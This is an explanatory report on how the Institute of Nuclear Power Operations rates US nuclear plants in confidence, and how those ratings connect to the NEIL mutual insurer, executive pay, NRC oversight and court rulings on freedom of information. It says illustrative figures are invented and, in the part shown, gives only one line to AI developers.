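# INPO's confidential nuclear plant ratings, their links to insurance and executive pay, and whether AI developers could be held to account the same way

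## What are INPO and NEIL, and why did nuclear operators create them?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a non-profit that the companies running US nuclear power plants founded in 1979 to evaluate and improve one another's plants. The same companies own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures them against damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. INPO gives each plant a single overall number, the plant rating, which it keeps from the public, and it shares its evaluation reports with NEIL. Both bodies were formed within two years of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most serious in the history of American nuclear power.

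### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained away, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the fuel melted. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident. It became known as the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny, and reported that October.

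The commission concluded that following government regulations would not by itself make plants safe, and that the industry also had to set and police its own standards. Zack Pate, an INPO official, quotes the passage in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, an article on the International Atomic Energy Agency's site. The commission also wanted accredited training for plant operators and their supervisors, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy organisation. NEI adds that a second inquiry, which the attorney Mitchell Rogovin led for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator of nuclear plants, reached many of the same conclusions.

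INPO says it was formally established in December 1979 and, in *Member Services*, describes this as a response to the commission's recommendations. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, on the trade site Reliabilityweb, says INPO was incorporated before the commission's final report. It credits utility chief executives who thought they could handle regulators and plant problems better together. The executives may have had the plan under way before October, and the commission's report may have sped it up, but that is a guess. Either way, the industry created INPO itself while Washington was deciding what to do about nuclear safety.

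The companies acted together because an accident at one plant could ruin the business for all of them. Camacho (2026), in the E&E News article *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes this as the premise of INPO and its information-sharing. He points to the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which stopped an expected revival of nuclear building in the United States and spurred Germany to close its reactors.

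### What INPO does, and how it differs from the NRC

INPO writes standards for running a nuclear plant, sends teams to compare each plant with them roughly every two years, and helps the weaker plants improve. Members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has, supply most of its operating budget of about $110 million. INPO's standards are often stricter than the federal rules, which the NRC inspects plants against and can enforce by law, but INPO has no legal power.

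These details come largely from INPO itself. It wrote the third part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US government released in May 2026 for other countries to review under the treaty. When INPO wrote its part in January 2025, it had 22 members, including every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

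INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from the member companies, so INPO is overseen by the people whose plants it evaluates. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders, including scientists, educators and business executives, is meant to balance this, but it only advises. INPO also borrows much of its expertise from the companies it judges. It has about 305 permanent employees and roughly 70 people on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time. For 2025 it expected another 650 or so to come for short assignments such as a plant visit. Someone who inspects the maintenance department at one plant may well work in the same department at another.

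If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It cannot fine a company or shut down a reactor.

The NRC and INPO still rely on each other. The NRC accepts training programmes accredited through INPO's process as consistent with its own training rules, and it uses operating data that INPO collects. INPO has committed to making sure the NRC learns of a breach of federal rules if the company has not reported it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", though he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to cut the NRC's own inspections.

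Membership is voluntary. Camacho counted nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs and found only one in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Yet every utility that runs a nuclear plant today belongs to INPO, and insurance may be one reason.

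### Who pays after a nuclear accident

After a serious nuclear accident, one insurer covers neighbours' claims for injuries, damaged property and the cost of leaving home. A different insurer covers the owner's costs of making the wrecked reactor safe and cleaning it up, as well as the income lost because it no longer produces electricity to sell.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurance companies, covers claims from the public under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957. Companies had been wary of entering the nuclear business because a catastrophe could bring enormous claims, and the public needed some assurance that money would be there to pay them. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the NRC, explains that the law addressed both concerns by capping what the industry could owe and setting up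 a way to pay claims promptly up to that cap. The Act also places all the liability on the plant's operator, so claimants need not prove who was at fault.

The money for claims comes in two layers, and the figures here are from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025). Each site carries $500 million of private insurance from ANI, for which the average annual premium was about $1.5 million in 2025. If claims exceed $500 million, the operators of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, and a court can add up to 5 percent to that. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total more than $16 billion. Congress would have to decide on any relief beyond that.

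The second layer is a retrospective premium, an extra payment that policyholders owe after large losses. The law limits it to about $7.9 million a year for each reactor, so a company could spend twenty years paying for an accident at another company's plant. Nuclear operators therefore have a direct financial stake in how other companies run their reactors, in addition to their concern for the industry's reputation.

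The Three Mile Island accident put little strain on this arrangement. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available, and they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The NRC was more alarmed that a company might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site, so after the accident it added a rule requiring insurance for that purpose.

The rule now requires at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at each reactor site. The money must go first to stabilizing the reactor and removing the contamination. The figure appears in NRC documents from July 2025 and May 2026. It could change because an executive order has told the agency to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). According to the NRC, only NEIL currently sells this insurance to plant owners.

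### Why the operators formed NEIL

Operators had begun to insure one another before the accident. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, a survey of nuclear liability insurance, reports that in the 1970s they set up their own insurers to compete with the commercial pools, starting in the United States in 1973. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* calls the 1973 insurer the forerunner of NEIL.

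NEIL followed in 1980. Its founders wanted it to issue two kinds of policy, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*, a trade notice. An excess property policy pays for damage once another property policy has run out. An accidental outage policy pays the owner while an accident keeps the plant from running. NEIL later absorbed another of the operators' insurers, Nuclear Mutual Limited. The founding date and the types of coverage suggest that operators created NEIL because of the Three Mile Island accident, which had just left the plant's owner with a long cleanup and a reactor that would never run again.

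NEIL writes essentially all the property insurance for US nuclear utilities, according to a June 2026 report by AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. NEIL (2025) says it aims to keep enough resources to pay for two losses at the full limit of its policies. It also employs nuclear engineers, who work with its members to prevent losses.

### How a mutual insurer works

NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, so it can return surplus money to them instead of keeping profit for shareholders. Members may also have to contribute more if losses are heavy. According to AM Best, NEIL can stop its payments to policyholders and can demand a retrospective premium of ten times a member's annual premium. It has never used this power. To ensure members could pay, NEIL requires them to hold a sound credit rating or put up collateral.

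In an example with invented numbers, ten companies that own one plant each form a mutual. Each pays a premium of $3 million a year, and after a few years the fund holds $60 million. One plant then suffers $100 million of damage. The fund covers only $60 million of it, so the mutual charges each member a retrospective premium of $4 million. Each member has then borne a tenth of the loss, partly through its earlier premiums and partly through the retrospective one.

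Suppose that before the accident the owner of that plant could have replaced a worn pump for $2 million, cutting the chance of the $100 million loss by five percentage points. The replacement would save $5 million on average, so an uninsured owner would make it. But a member of the mutual bears only a tenth of any loss, so it would save only $500,000 on average. If it considered only the money, it would keep the old pump, and the other nine companies would carry most of the added risk. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

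The other nine companies can protect themselves if they can see the state of the plant. They could charge its owner an extra $2 million for as long as the pump goes unrepaired, which would make the repair the cheaper option again, or they could make the repair a condition of cover. Both remedies depend on reliable knowledge of how well each company runs its plant. Charging everyone the same premium would not encourage the owner to repair the pump. INPO's evaluations provide that kind of knowledge, and the mutual's members can agree to share it because they are the same companies that belong to INPO.

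The example leaves out other reasons a real owner might replace the pump, such as fear of the NRC, loss of reputation and uninsured costs. In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) examines how much insurance changes behaviour at actual plants by comparing premiums for liability and property cover with measures of nuclear safety.

### Three uses of a rating

An insurer can use a plant's rating to set its price or the conditions of cover. In its part of the national report, INPO says that its evaluation results affect its members' insurance rates, and that members who belong to NEIL have instructed it to give NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL reads these for problems that could affect whether it will insure them. INPO does not say there how much money is involved.

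A company's board can tie executive bonuses to an INPO measure, so that executives earn more when their plants do well on it. Investors who can see the rating, or something that tracks it, could treat it as a sign of how well a company is run and how likely it is to face a long and expensive shutdown. INPO also draws influence from the threat of heavier federal regulation if the industry fails to police itself, and from the pressure that chief executives put on one another when a plant falls behind.

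Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have boards and investors and buy insurance, but they have no equivalent of INPO.

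## How does INPO rate a plant, and what does the number mean?

After each visit to a plant, INPO rates it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and gives the rating to the owner's chief executive. Plants also send INPO operating data every month, and INPO uses this kind of data to calculate a separate composite score, the INPO index. The rating depends on judgement rather than a formula, so a plant can have a good rating and a poor index score, or the reverse.

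Most public knowledge of the procedure comes from INPO's own descriptions. The fullest are its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and the part it wrote for the NRC's latest national report. The NRC's public files also contain a few complete evaluations from the early 1980s.

### Who visits, and how often

INPO now visits each plant about every two years. In 1991 the interval was about 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Visits now alternate between a full peer review and a smaller "continuum site visit", which INPO introduced in 2021 to replace its earlier evaluations. A plant should therefore have a full peer review about every four years. These reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry set up after the 1986 Chernobyl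 accident. INPO organises both kinds of visit because it runs WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers the US plants.

A full peer review has usually involved 18 to 25 people. INPO employees work alongside operators and managers from other companies, including some from abroad, and a senior industry executive has often joined as an adviser. A continuum site visit may need only four people: the INPO employee who follows the plant between visits, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one person from the industry.

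INPO sends a larger team if it is worried about the plant's performance. This spares well-run plants some disruption, but it depends on INPO knowing which plants are well run. If a plant's standards have begun to slip but its data don't show it, INPO could send a small team just when the plant needs a large one. The next full peer review might find the problem, but it could be two years away.

### What the team looks for

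The evaluators compare the plant with standards called the Performance Objectives and Criteria, which INPO and WANO publish jointly. The standards cover 15 areas. Some areas, such as operations, maintenance and chemistry, match a plant's departments. Others, such as equipment reliability and how well staff learn from events at other plants, involve several departments. INPO says the objectives are hard to meet consistently, so evaluators should expect to find shortcomings even at a very good plant.

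Before the visit, evaluators study the plant's data, and some go early to watch a refuelling shutdown or another busy period. During the visit, they test control-room crews on a simulator, using abnormal conditions and emergencies that a crew may never face in the real plant. Where they can, they also watch the reactor start up or shut down and attend fire and emergency drills.

INPO's evaluators also assess safety culture, the values and habits that lead people to put nuclear safety first. INPO gave this more weight after 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found serious corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO concluded that a weak safety culture had contributed. Its evaluators now consider safety culture throughout a visit and discuss it with the chief executive at the end.

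### From findings to a rating

In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, explains that when evaluators find a large enough gap between the plant and the standards, they write it up with its causes as an "area for improvement". The team presents its results at an exit meeting. In the early 1980s the company then had several weeks to reply before INPO finished its report. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, for example, INPO held the exit meeting on 6 March 1981 and reviewed the findings and responses with the company's managers on 19 May. In 2007 the final report still included the company's promises to fix each problem, and later teams checked whether it had kept them.

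INPO does not seem to use a formula to turn findings into a rating. When it first assessed plants this way, it relied on the evaluations and on the judgement of its team managers and senior managers. The chief executive learns the result at the exit meeting.

The team may also raise worries there that it cannot fully document. INPO says these comments are often intuitive and are meant to help the company deal with a problem before it affects the plant. Since 2021, INPO has added a summary of whether good performance is likely to last. Its department managers also forecast how the plant will do over the next six months in each of 13 areas.

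### What an evaluation looks like: the Hatch plant

The NRC released evaluations of 13 plants, written between 1981 and 1983, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request (NRC, 2020). Most are 30 to 50 pages long. The NRC's files also include INPO's *Evaluation of Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (1982), which came from INPO's first visit to the two-reactor plant in rural Georgia in October and November 1981.

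The team concluded that the plant was in satisfactory condition and that qualified people were running it safely. It praised the operator, Georgia Power, for building new training facilities and holding monthly performance meetings that corporate executives attended. It named five main areas for improvement, including the physical condition of parts of the plant and the enforcement of radiation protection rules.

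Numbered findings follow this summary, and most include a recommendation and the company's response. Staff had attached unofficial notes and drawings to the control panels, and nobody was responsible for keeping them correct. Georgia Power removed them the day before the exit meeting. Technicians sometimes cut the power to equipment without following the plant's procedure for isolating and tagging it. Some valves had no readable labels, and steam was leaking near the condenser of one reactor. Refresher training for operators without NRC licences had lapsed for several months, and the company promised to restart it by March 1982.

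The evaluators saw a number of faults that nobody had entered in the plant's maintenance system, so the list of open repairs made the plant seem to be in better condition than it was. This matters for any rating that relies on a company's own records.

INPO mentioned good practices only when they were unusual, since it saw no use in telling Georgia Power about things that most plants already did. The report is therefore mostly criticism, even though INPO judged the plant safe. The Tennessee Valley Authority likewise noted, in its reply to INPO's (1981) evaluation of its Sequoyah plant, that INPO had compared the plant with standards of excellence. A long list of findings does not show that a plant is dangerous, which is one of the industry's reasons for keeping evaluations confidential.

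The summary of the Hatch report contains no overall grade, because INPO had not yet begun to give them.

### What the grades mean

INPO first assessed plants' overall performance in 1983, when it prepared indicators on each plant for its annual workshop for chief executives. Most of these concerned how fully the plant took part in INPO's programmes, but one was the overall assessment. INPO says managers wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with its standards. Its board agreed that INPO should make an overall assessment after every evaluation, and INPO later turned this into a scale from 1 to 5.

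INPO described the grades in its 2007 report. A 1 means excellent. Plants with a 1 or a 2 have strong leaders who look for their own faults, equipment that works exceptionally well, and training that improves performance. At plants with a 3 or a 4, leaders may not set high standards, equipment problems may be widespread, and staff may lack basic knowledge or skills in several areas. A 5 means the margin to nuclear safety is "substantially reduced". INPO said then that it had not given a 5 in more than a decade.

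The most important boundary seems to be between 2 and 3, since INPO describes 1 and 2 in similar terms and groups 3 with 4. By INPO's description, a 4 is a serious criticism, but not a finding that the plant has lost much of its safety margin. INPO does not appear to have published any estimate of how much more likely an accident is at a plant with a worse grade.

INPO's standards have also risen over time. INPO said in 2007 that the number of plants rated 1 or 2 had stayed fairly constant even as it expected more of them. A plant that earned a 2 in both 1990 and 2005 had probably improved in between. INPO reported in 2025 that the number of plants with lower grades had fallen substantially. That might reflect better plants, more generous grading or the closure of weak plants, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without seeing the ratings.

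INPO kept the scale when it redesigned its visits in 2021. In January 2025, it still described a continuum site visit as ending with an overall assessment from 1 to 5. It also lists assigning these scores among the powers its members have given it.

### What happens between visits

A rating can be two years old before INPO replaces it. In 2014, INPO began monitoring all plants continuously to notice problems sooner. An INPO employee typically follows about six plants. INPO sends each plant's managers a summary of its current view of the plant twice a quarter.

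Since 2021 INPO has also placed each plant in a monitoring category. "Monitoring" is for plants that perform best and have a record of fixing their own weaknesses, and they get only routine contact from INPO. "Augmented Monitoring" is for plants that are strong overall but have gaps that need a detailed plan. "Full Monitoring" is for plants that pose a higher risk to the industry and cannot recover without outside help. INPO can put the most worrying of these under "Special Focus".

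The category depends on how a plant performs now and how likely INPO thinks it is to keep performing well, so two plants with the same rating could be in different categories. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that just under 70 percent of plants were in the lightest category, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030. His figure appears to include the foreign plants that INPO oversees for WANO, so the proportion for US plants alone may differ.

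### How the INPO index works

INPO calculates the index without a visit, by combining into one score figures that plants report, such as how much electricity they produced and how often their reactors shut down unexpectedly. According to NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), the index covers reactor performance, safety systems, worker safety, radiation exposure and control of the plant's water chemistry.

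WANO has a similar index. Robert Willard, INPO's chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2019 that it combined 12 measures of safety and reliability, including unplanned shutdowns, fuel condition and the industrial accident rate. Plant owners use such scores to compare themselves with one another. Ontario Power Generation's *2024 Nuclear Benchmarking Report* (2024) includes a WANO index and rolling averages of individual measures.

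INPO does not appear to publish the weights, maximum score or time period of its index, so the example below uses invented weights, a maximum of 100 points and a two-year period. INPO uses a two-year rolling average for at least one other measure, the reliability of plants' electrical supplies. The formulas for two of the indicators are real and come from CNSC, the Canadian nuclear regulator.

Suppose a plant has one 1,000-megawatt reactor. Over two years, or 17,520 hours, it could produce at most 17.52 million megawatt-hours of electricity. One planned 30-day refueling shutdown reduces that by 0.72 million, to 16.8 million.

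- The capability factor is the share of the maximum that the plant was able to produce after planned and unplanned losses. Here it is 16.8 ÷ 17.52, or 95.9 percent.
- The forced loss rate is the energy lost to unplanned shutdowns and power reductions, as a share of what the plant could have produced outside its refuelling outages. Here it is zero.

Now suppose a transformer fails, the reactor shuts down automatically, and replacing the transformer takes 35 days. The plant loses another 0.84 million megawatt-hours. The capability factor falls to 15.96 ÷ 17.52, or 91.1 percent. The forced loss rate rises to 0.84 ÷ 16.8, or 5 percent.

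In the invented index, a plant earns 20 points for a capability factor of 95 percent or more and none for 85 percent or less. It earns 20 points for a forced loss rate of 1 percent or less and none for 6 percent or more. Values between those limits earn proportional points. A plant earns 10 points if it has no automatic shutdowns and 5 if it has one. The plant earns all 50 points available for the remaining indicators.

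| Indicator | No forced shutdown | 5-day shutdown | 35-day shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability factor (20 points) | 20 | 20 | 12.2 |
| Forced loss rate (20 points) | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Automatic shutdowns (10 points) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| All other indicators (50 points) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Index (100 points) | 100 | 95 | 71.2 |

The plant loses 5 points for the same failure if a spare transformer is on site and nearly 29 if it has to wait for one. Most of the difference comes from lost production, and the reactor may have been equally safe in both cases. A long shutdown also lowers two indicators at once, because the capability factor and the forced loss rate both count the lost energy. The penalty lasts until the shutdown falls outside the two-year period, however well the plant runs in the meantime. The real index may differ in all these respects, but any index that gives weight to output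 will have some of the same features, which matters when a company uses the index to set bonuses.

### Why the rating and the index can disagree

Evaluators can criticise a plant for something that has not yet caused any trouble. The notes on Hatch's control panels and the missing labels on its valves could have confused an operator during an emergency, but they would not have changed any of the indicators in the example until that happened. A plant with careless habits could have a high index for years and still receive a 3 from INPO.

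If a transformer fails because of a manufacturing defect, the index will drop, but evaluators may still decide that the plant had maintained the transformer properly and that the crew handled the shutdown well.

The index has also become less useful for telling plants apart as the industry has improved. The typical US plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000, according to NEI. NEI also reports that plants in the bottom quarter of the INPO index in about 2020 did better than the median plant had in 2006. If most plants earn nearly full marks, small differences in the index may reflect luck more than skill, and an evaluator's view of how a plant is run becomes more valuable.

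Judgement can also miss serious problems. In the summer of 1984, the NRC inspected how well managers controlled the work at Davis-Besse. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators. NRC staff told GAO that their inspection programme, which concentrated on management controls, had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. They considered INPO's evaluations similar, though more comprehensive. The NRC replaced these inspections with ones that examined the equipment itself. INPO's visits also did not prevent the corrosion that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002.

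INPO has tried to reduce this weakness with separate technical visits. In 2004 it began sending specialists to examine main generators, after the number of failures that stopped or delayed production doubled between 1999 and 2003. It has run similar programmes for transformers, steam generators and reactor vessels. The results can inform the next evaluation, so a rating need not depend entirely on what a general team sees in one visit.

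INPO's data analysis has become more complicated. Since 2014 it has used a model called the Plant Performance Indicator, which soon included neural networks, a machine-learning technique. INPO has not publicly explained how this model relates to the INPO index. An outsider would need more than a list of weights to reproduce a score from a neural network.

### What chief executives know about one another's plants

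Each chief executive hears the rating of their own company's plant at the exit meeting. The public documents are less clear about who hears the ratings of other plants. INPO gave the indicators it prepared in 1983 to every chief executive, but its account doesn't make clear whether each saw the results for all plants or only their own. INPO soon began sharing its overall assessment of a plant privately with the chief executive of the company that ran it. GAO found in 1991 that INPO provided its evaluation reports to member utilities, which could mean that each company saw only its own reports or other companies' as well.

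INPO now tells members that the details of a plant's evaluation are private and not to be shared. It has not said publicly whether it still presents ratings by name at its annual conference for chief executives.

Chief executives are likely to know when another company's plant is in trouble, even if they do not know its exact rating. Place told Gallier that companies can compare their plants with the rest of the industry on INPO's shared indicators, so a poor record of shutdowns is hard to hide. Company employees also serve on evaluation teams, where they see other plants up close. If a company does not do what INPO asks, its representatives may have to appear before the other chief executives on INPO's board.

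## Why are the ratings confidential, and what can regulators and investors see?

INPO keeps its plant ratings and evaluation reports confidential because it believes plant staff would speak less freely, and companies would cooperate less, if outsiders could read them. NRC inspectors can read the reports at the plants. Investors have no right to see them, so they rely on the NRC's findings, operating data and whatever companies choose to reveal. In 1992, a federal appeals court upheld the confidentiality of INPO's reports on mishaps at plants, and in 2019 the Supreme Court widened the protection for private business information.

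### The case for secrecy

INPO officials told GAO for its 1991 audit that people at a plant would be less open with evaluators if the reports became public, so INPO would learn less from that plant and from others. They also expected companies to become defensive, since a company that had to answer in public for every criticism might do only what the rules required. Finally, they feared that publication would turn INPO into a kind of regulator, when its purpose was to help companies go beyond legal standards.

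Evaluators probably have their own reasons to prefer privacy. If a state regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer could use a report, evaluators might leave out worries that they cannot fully document. Other nuclear companies might also hesitate to lend staff to INPO if those employees' criticisms of another plant became news.

All of this is plausible, but it rests mostly on the word of INPO, which has an interest in keeping its reports private. The best test would be to ask plant workers whether confidentiality affects what they tell evaluators. In the court case described below, judges asked for that testimony but then decided the matter without it.

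### The case against secrecy

People who live near a plant would suffer most from a serious release of radiation, and the owner's shareholders could lose much of their investment, but neither group can see INPO's assessment of the plant. In 1991, not every insurer could see these assessments either. GAO reported that INPO gave its evaluation reports to NEIL but not to ANI, which covers claims from the public.

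Secrecy also prevents outsiders from comparing INPO's ratings with later breakdowns to check whether it grades plants too generously. Releasing the ratings after about ten years would allow that comparison, and would probably harm candour less than releasing them immediately, since most of the managers concerned would have moved on.

Publicity might also push a reluctant owner to make repairs sooner. Owners already face pressure from INPO, NEIL and other owners' chief executives, so the dispute is partly about how much public pressure could add.

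### What the NRC can read

The NRC stations inspectors at each plant. Rules the NRC revised in August 1990 required them to read every INPO evaluation of their plant, compare it with the NRC's own results and record that they had read it. They also had to check that the company had reported any significant safety problem INPO found. But they could not take the report away, copy it for colleagues or use it as a basis for regulatory action. If a report raised an urgent safety question, an inspector could ask the company what it was doing about it, provided the regional office agreed.

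The ban on taking copies probably also protected INPO from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records held by a federal agency. NRC staff told GAO that their agreement with INPO could not prevent disclosure, and that they would release an INPO report they held if the law required it. If inspectors only read a report in the plant manager's office, the NRC has no copy to release.

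Until August 1990, the NRC let inspectors decide which INPO reports to read. It changed the rule after a dispute over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. In April 1990, a House subcommittee complained that the NRC had given the plant a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on safety there. The NRC replied that it did not need to read every INPO document, because companies had to report serious problems anyway, but it then decided that its staff should read all the evaluations.

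GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, and could not find a case where the NRC had used one. NRC staff called INPO's findings very general and said inspectors usually knew about significant problems already. If they were right, the public would learn less from the evaluations than critics hope, and publishing them might do less damage than INPO fears.

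The NRC had relied on INPO more heavily in the early 1980s. In 1981 it sent special teams to ten plants to examine how managers controlled the work. It then cut these visits to three to six a year because INPO had begun similar evaluations. As a result, evaluations whose results the public could not read replaced some of the government's scrutiny.

GAO's main criticism was about warnings of equipment and operating problems. The NRC was publishing about 90 information notices a year, alerting plant owners to problems that might affect them. In about 12 cases over two years, it dropped a planned notice because INPO had already sent the industry a confidential warning. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, which could disable a safety system. Another involved a power loss at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, after poor drainage caused an electrical fault and a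 maintenance crew put a cable in the wrong spot.

Plant owners received a warning in each case, so dropping the notices did not necessarily make any plant less safe. Some of the facts were public, because owners must report such events to the NRC. But the public did not learn that the NRC thought similar events could happen elsewhere. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry.

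### The Critical Mass lawsuit

The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, began trying to obtain INPO's confidential warnings in the early 1980s. In August 1982, the NRC replied to a request covering 19 categories of document and identified two kinds of event report that INPO had sent it. In 1984, the group asked for reports from INPO's Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network, which analyses mishaps and warns other plants about them. The group did not ask for plant ratings.

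The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential commercial information. The group sued. Under the 1974 precedent *National Parks*, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or cause substantial competitive harm to whoever supplied it.

The case went back and forth for eight years, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

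- **1986:** The trial judge ruled for the NRC. It could have ordered plant owners to hand over the reports, but he thought it would get franker and timelier ones if INPO supplied them willingly.
- **1987:** A panel of appeals judges sent the case back. Because the NRC could compel the reports, it had to show that compulsion would probably make them less valuable.
- **1990:** The trial judge ruled for the NRC again, because release would harm the agency's efficiency and its cooperation with INPO.
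- **1991:** A second panel rejected that reasoning too. It asked for testimony from "working-level employees" about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO.

The NRC and INPO then asked the full court to hear the case. It agreed, set aside the 1991 ruling and decided in their favor in 1992 by seven votes to four. The majority kept the *National Parks* test for information that the government requires. It created a much simpler rule for information supplied voluntarily: it is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports were confidential under that rule.

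The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that people will stop cooperating with a government that breaks their confidence. They therefore assumed that disclosure would reduce candour, which the 1991 panel had wanted the NRC and INPO to prove.

The campaigners warned that an agency and an industry could now agree to call information voluntary to hide it. They alleged that the NRC had planned to require much wider reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public.

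Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, wrote the dissent. She argued that a company could now make a category of information confidential by withholding it for long enough. She also thought INPO's reports would help the public judge whether the NRC was doing its job. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to a notice from the Department of Justice.

The ruling's reasoning would probably also cover any evaluation report or plant rating that the NRC held. But the ruling only limits what the government must release. It does not stop a company from publishing its own rating, although INPO tells its members to keep the details of evaluations private.

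### How *Argus Leader* changed the law

The Supreme Court considered the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores received in food-stamp payments. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures. The Court reversed them by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Ginsburg, by then a justice, was among the three who dissented in part.

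The Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government has promised to keep it private. This wording leaves open whether the promise is always necessary.

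*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), a Food and Drug Law Institute commentary, describes the Supreme Court as rejecting the framework of both *National Parks* and *Critical Mass*. But the Court's new test closely resembles the 1992 *Critical Mass* rule for information submitted voluntarily, and it also applies to information the government requires.

It therefore matters much less whether the NRC gets INPO's reports voluntarily or by order. Before 2019, if the NRC had ordered plant owners to hand over their ratings, it might have had to show, in order to withhold them, that publication would do those owners substantial competitive harm or damage the quality of the information. Now it could probably withhold the ratings if INPO had kept them private and the NRC had promised to do the same. The Congressional Research Service (2019) suggested that the wider protection could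 make some companies more willing to share information with the government. That could help the NRC without giving the public any more information. Congress could still pass a law requiring publication.

### INPO's complaint about public numbers

While INPO kept its ratings private, the NRC published its own. Under its Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP) programme, the NRC gave every plant scores from 1 (best) to 3 in several areas. NRC staff also tracked performance indicators, such as how often a reactor shut down unexpectedly, and often mentioned them in these assessments.

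In September 1989, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the NRC to object. Taylor, the NRC's acting head of staff, sent the letter and a proposed reply to the agency's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989).

Pate worried most that an operator who knew the NRC was counting shutdowns might hesitate to make a necessary one. He found shutdowns mentioned in 37 of 61 recent SALP reports. He compared this with the federal aviation regulator, which requires certain equipment to work before take-off but does not press airlines to cancel fewer flights. Pate cited several events since early 1988 in which operators were slow to shut down a reactor by hand, though he accepted that he could not directly attribute the delays to NRC pressure.

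Pate also described a plant where NRC regional staff had pressed managers to reduce the repair backlog. Workers became reluctant to report faults, and an INPO team found an exceptionally large share of the plant's defects missing from its repair system. This is better evidence for INPO's general argument, because it shows people hiding a problem when an outsider judges them by a number. But the pressure came from a regulator, and outsiders could not check the story because Pate did not name the plant.

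INPO had spent years developing performance indicators, urged companies to set goals for them and published industry-wide results. It still relied mainly on plant visits, because an indicator could lag behind a plant's real condition by months or years. Pate wanted senior executives to control how the indicators were used. He asked the NRC to stop publishing the number of manual shutdowns and to remove performance indicators from its SALP reports. He also wanted the NRC to discourage state regulators from tying a utility's permitted profits to particular results.

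Taylor's staff generally disagreed. They did not think Pate's examples showed widespread misuse, but they planned to reaffirm the NRC's policy and clarify its guidance because the figures were easy to misinterpret.

Pate's objection seems stronger for an indicator than for a plant rating. An operator can lower its count of shutdowns by delaying one, but an INPO team that visits the plant may notice the delay. The objection would also apply to company bonuses tied to good results on such indicators.

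### The NRC's public scores and their end

The companies continued to object to SALP scores in the 1990s. In 1995 the NRC asked for comments on changes to the programme, which by then covered four areas of work, including operations and support functions. Taylor, now the NRC's permanent head of staff, reported the results to the commissioners in *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996). Twenty-one replies came from plant owners who together ran 65 reactors, and one came from NEI. More than half of the replies criticised the scores, though the NRC had not asked about them.

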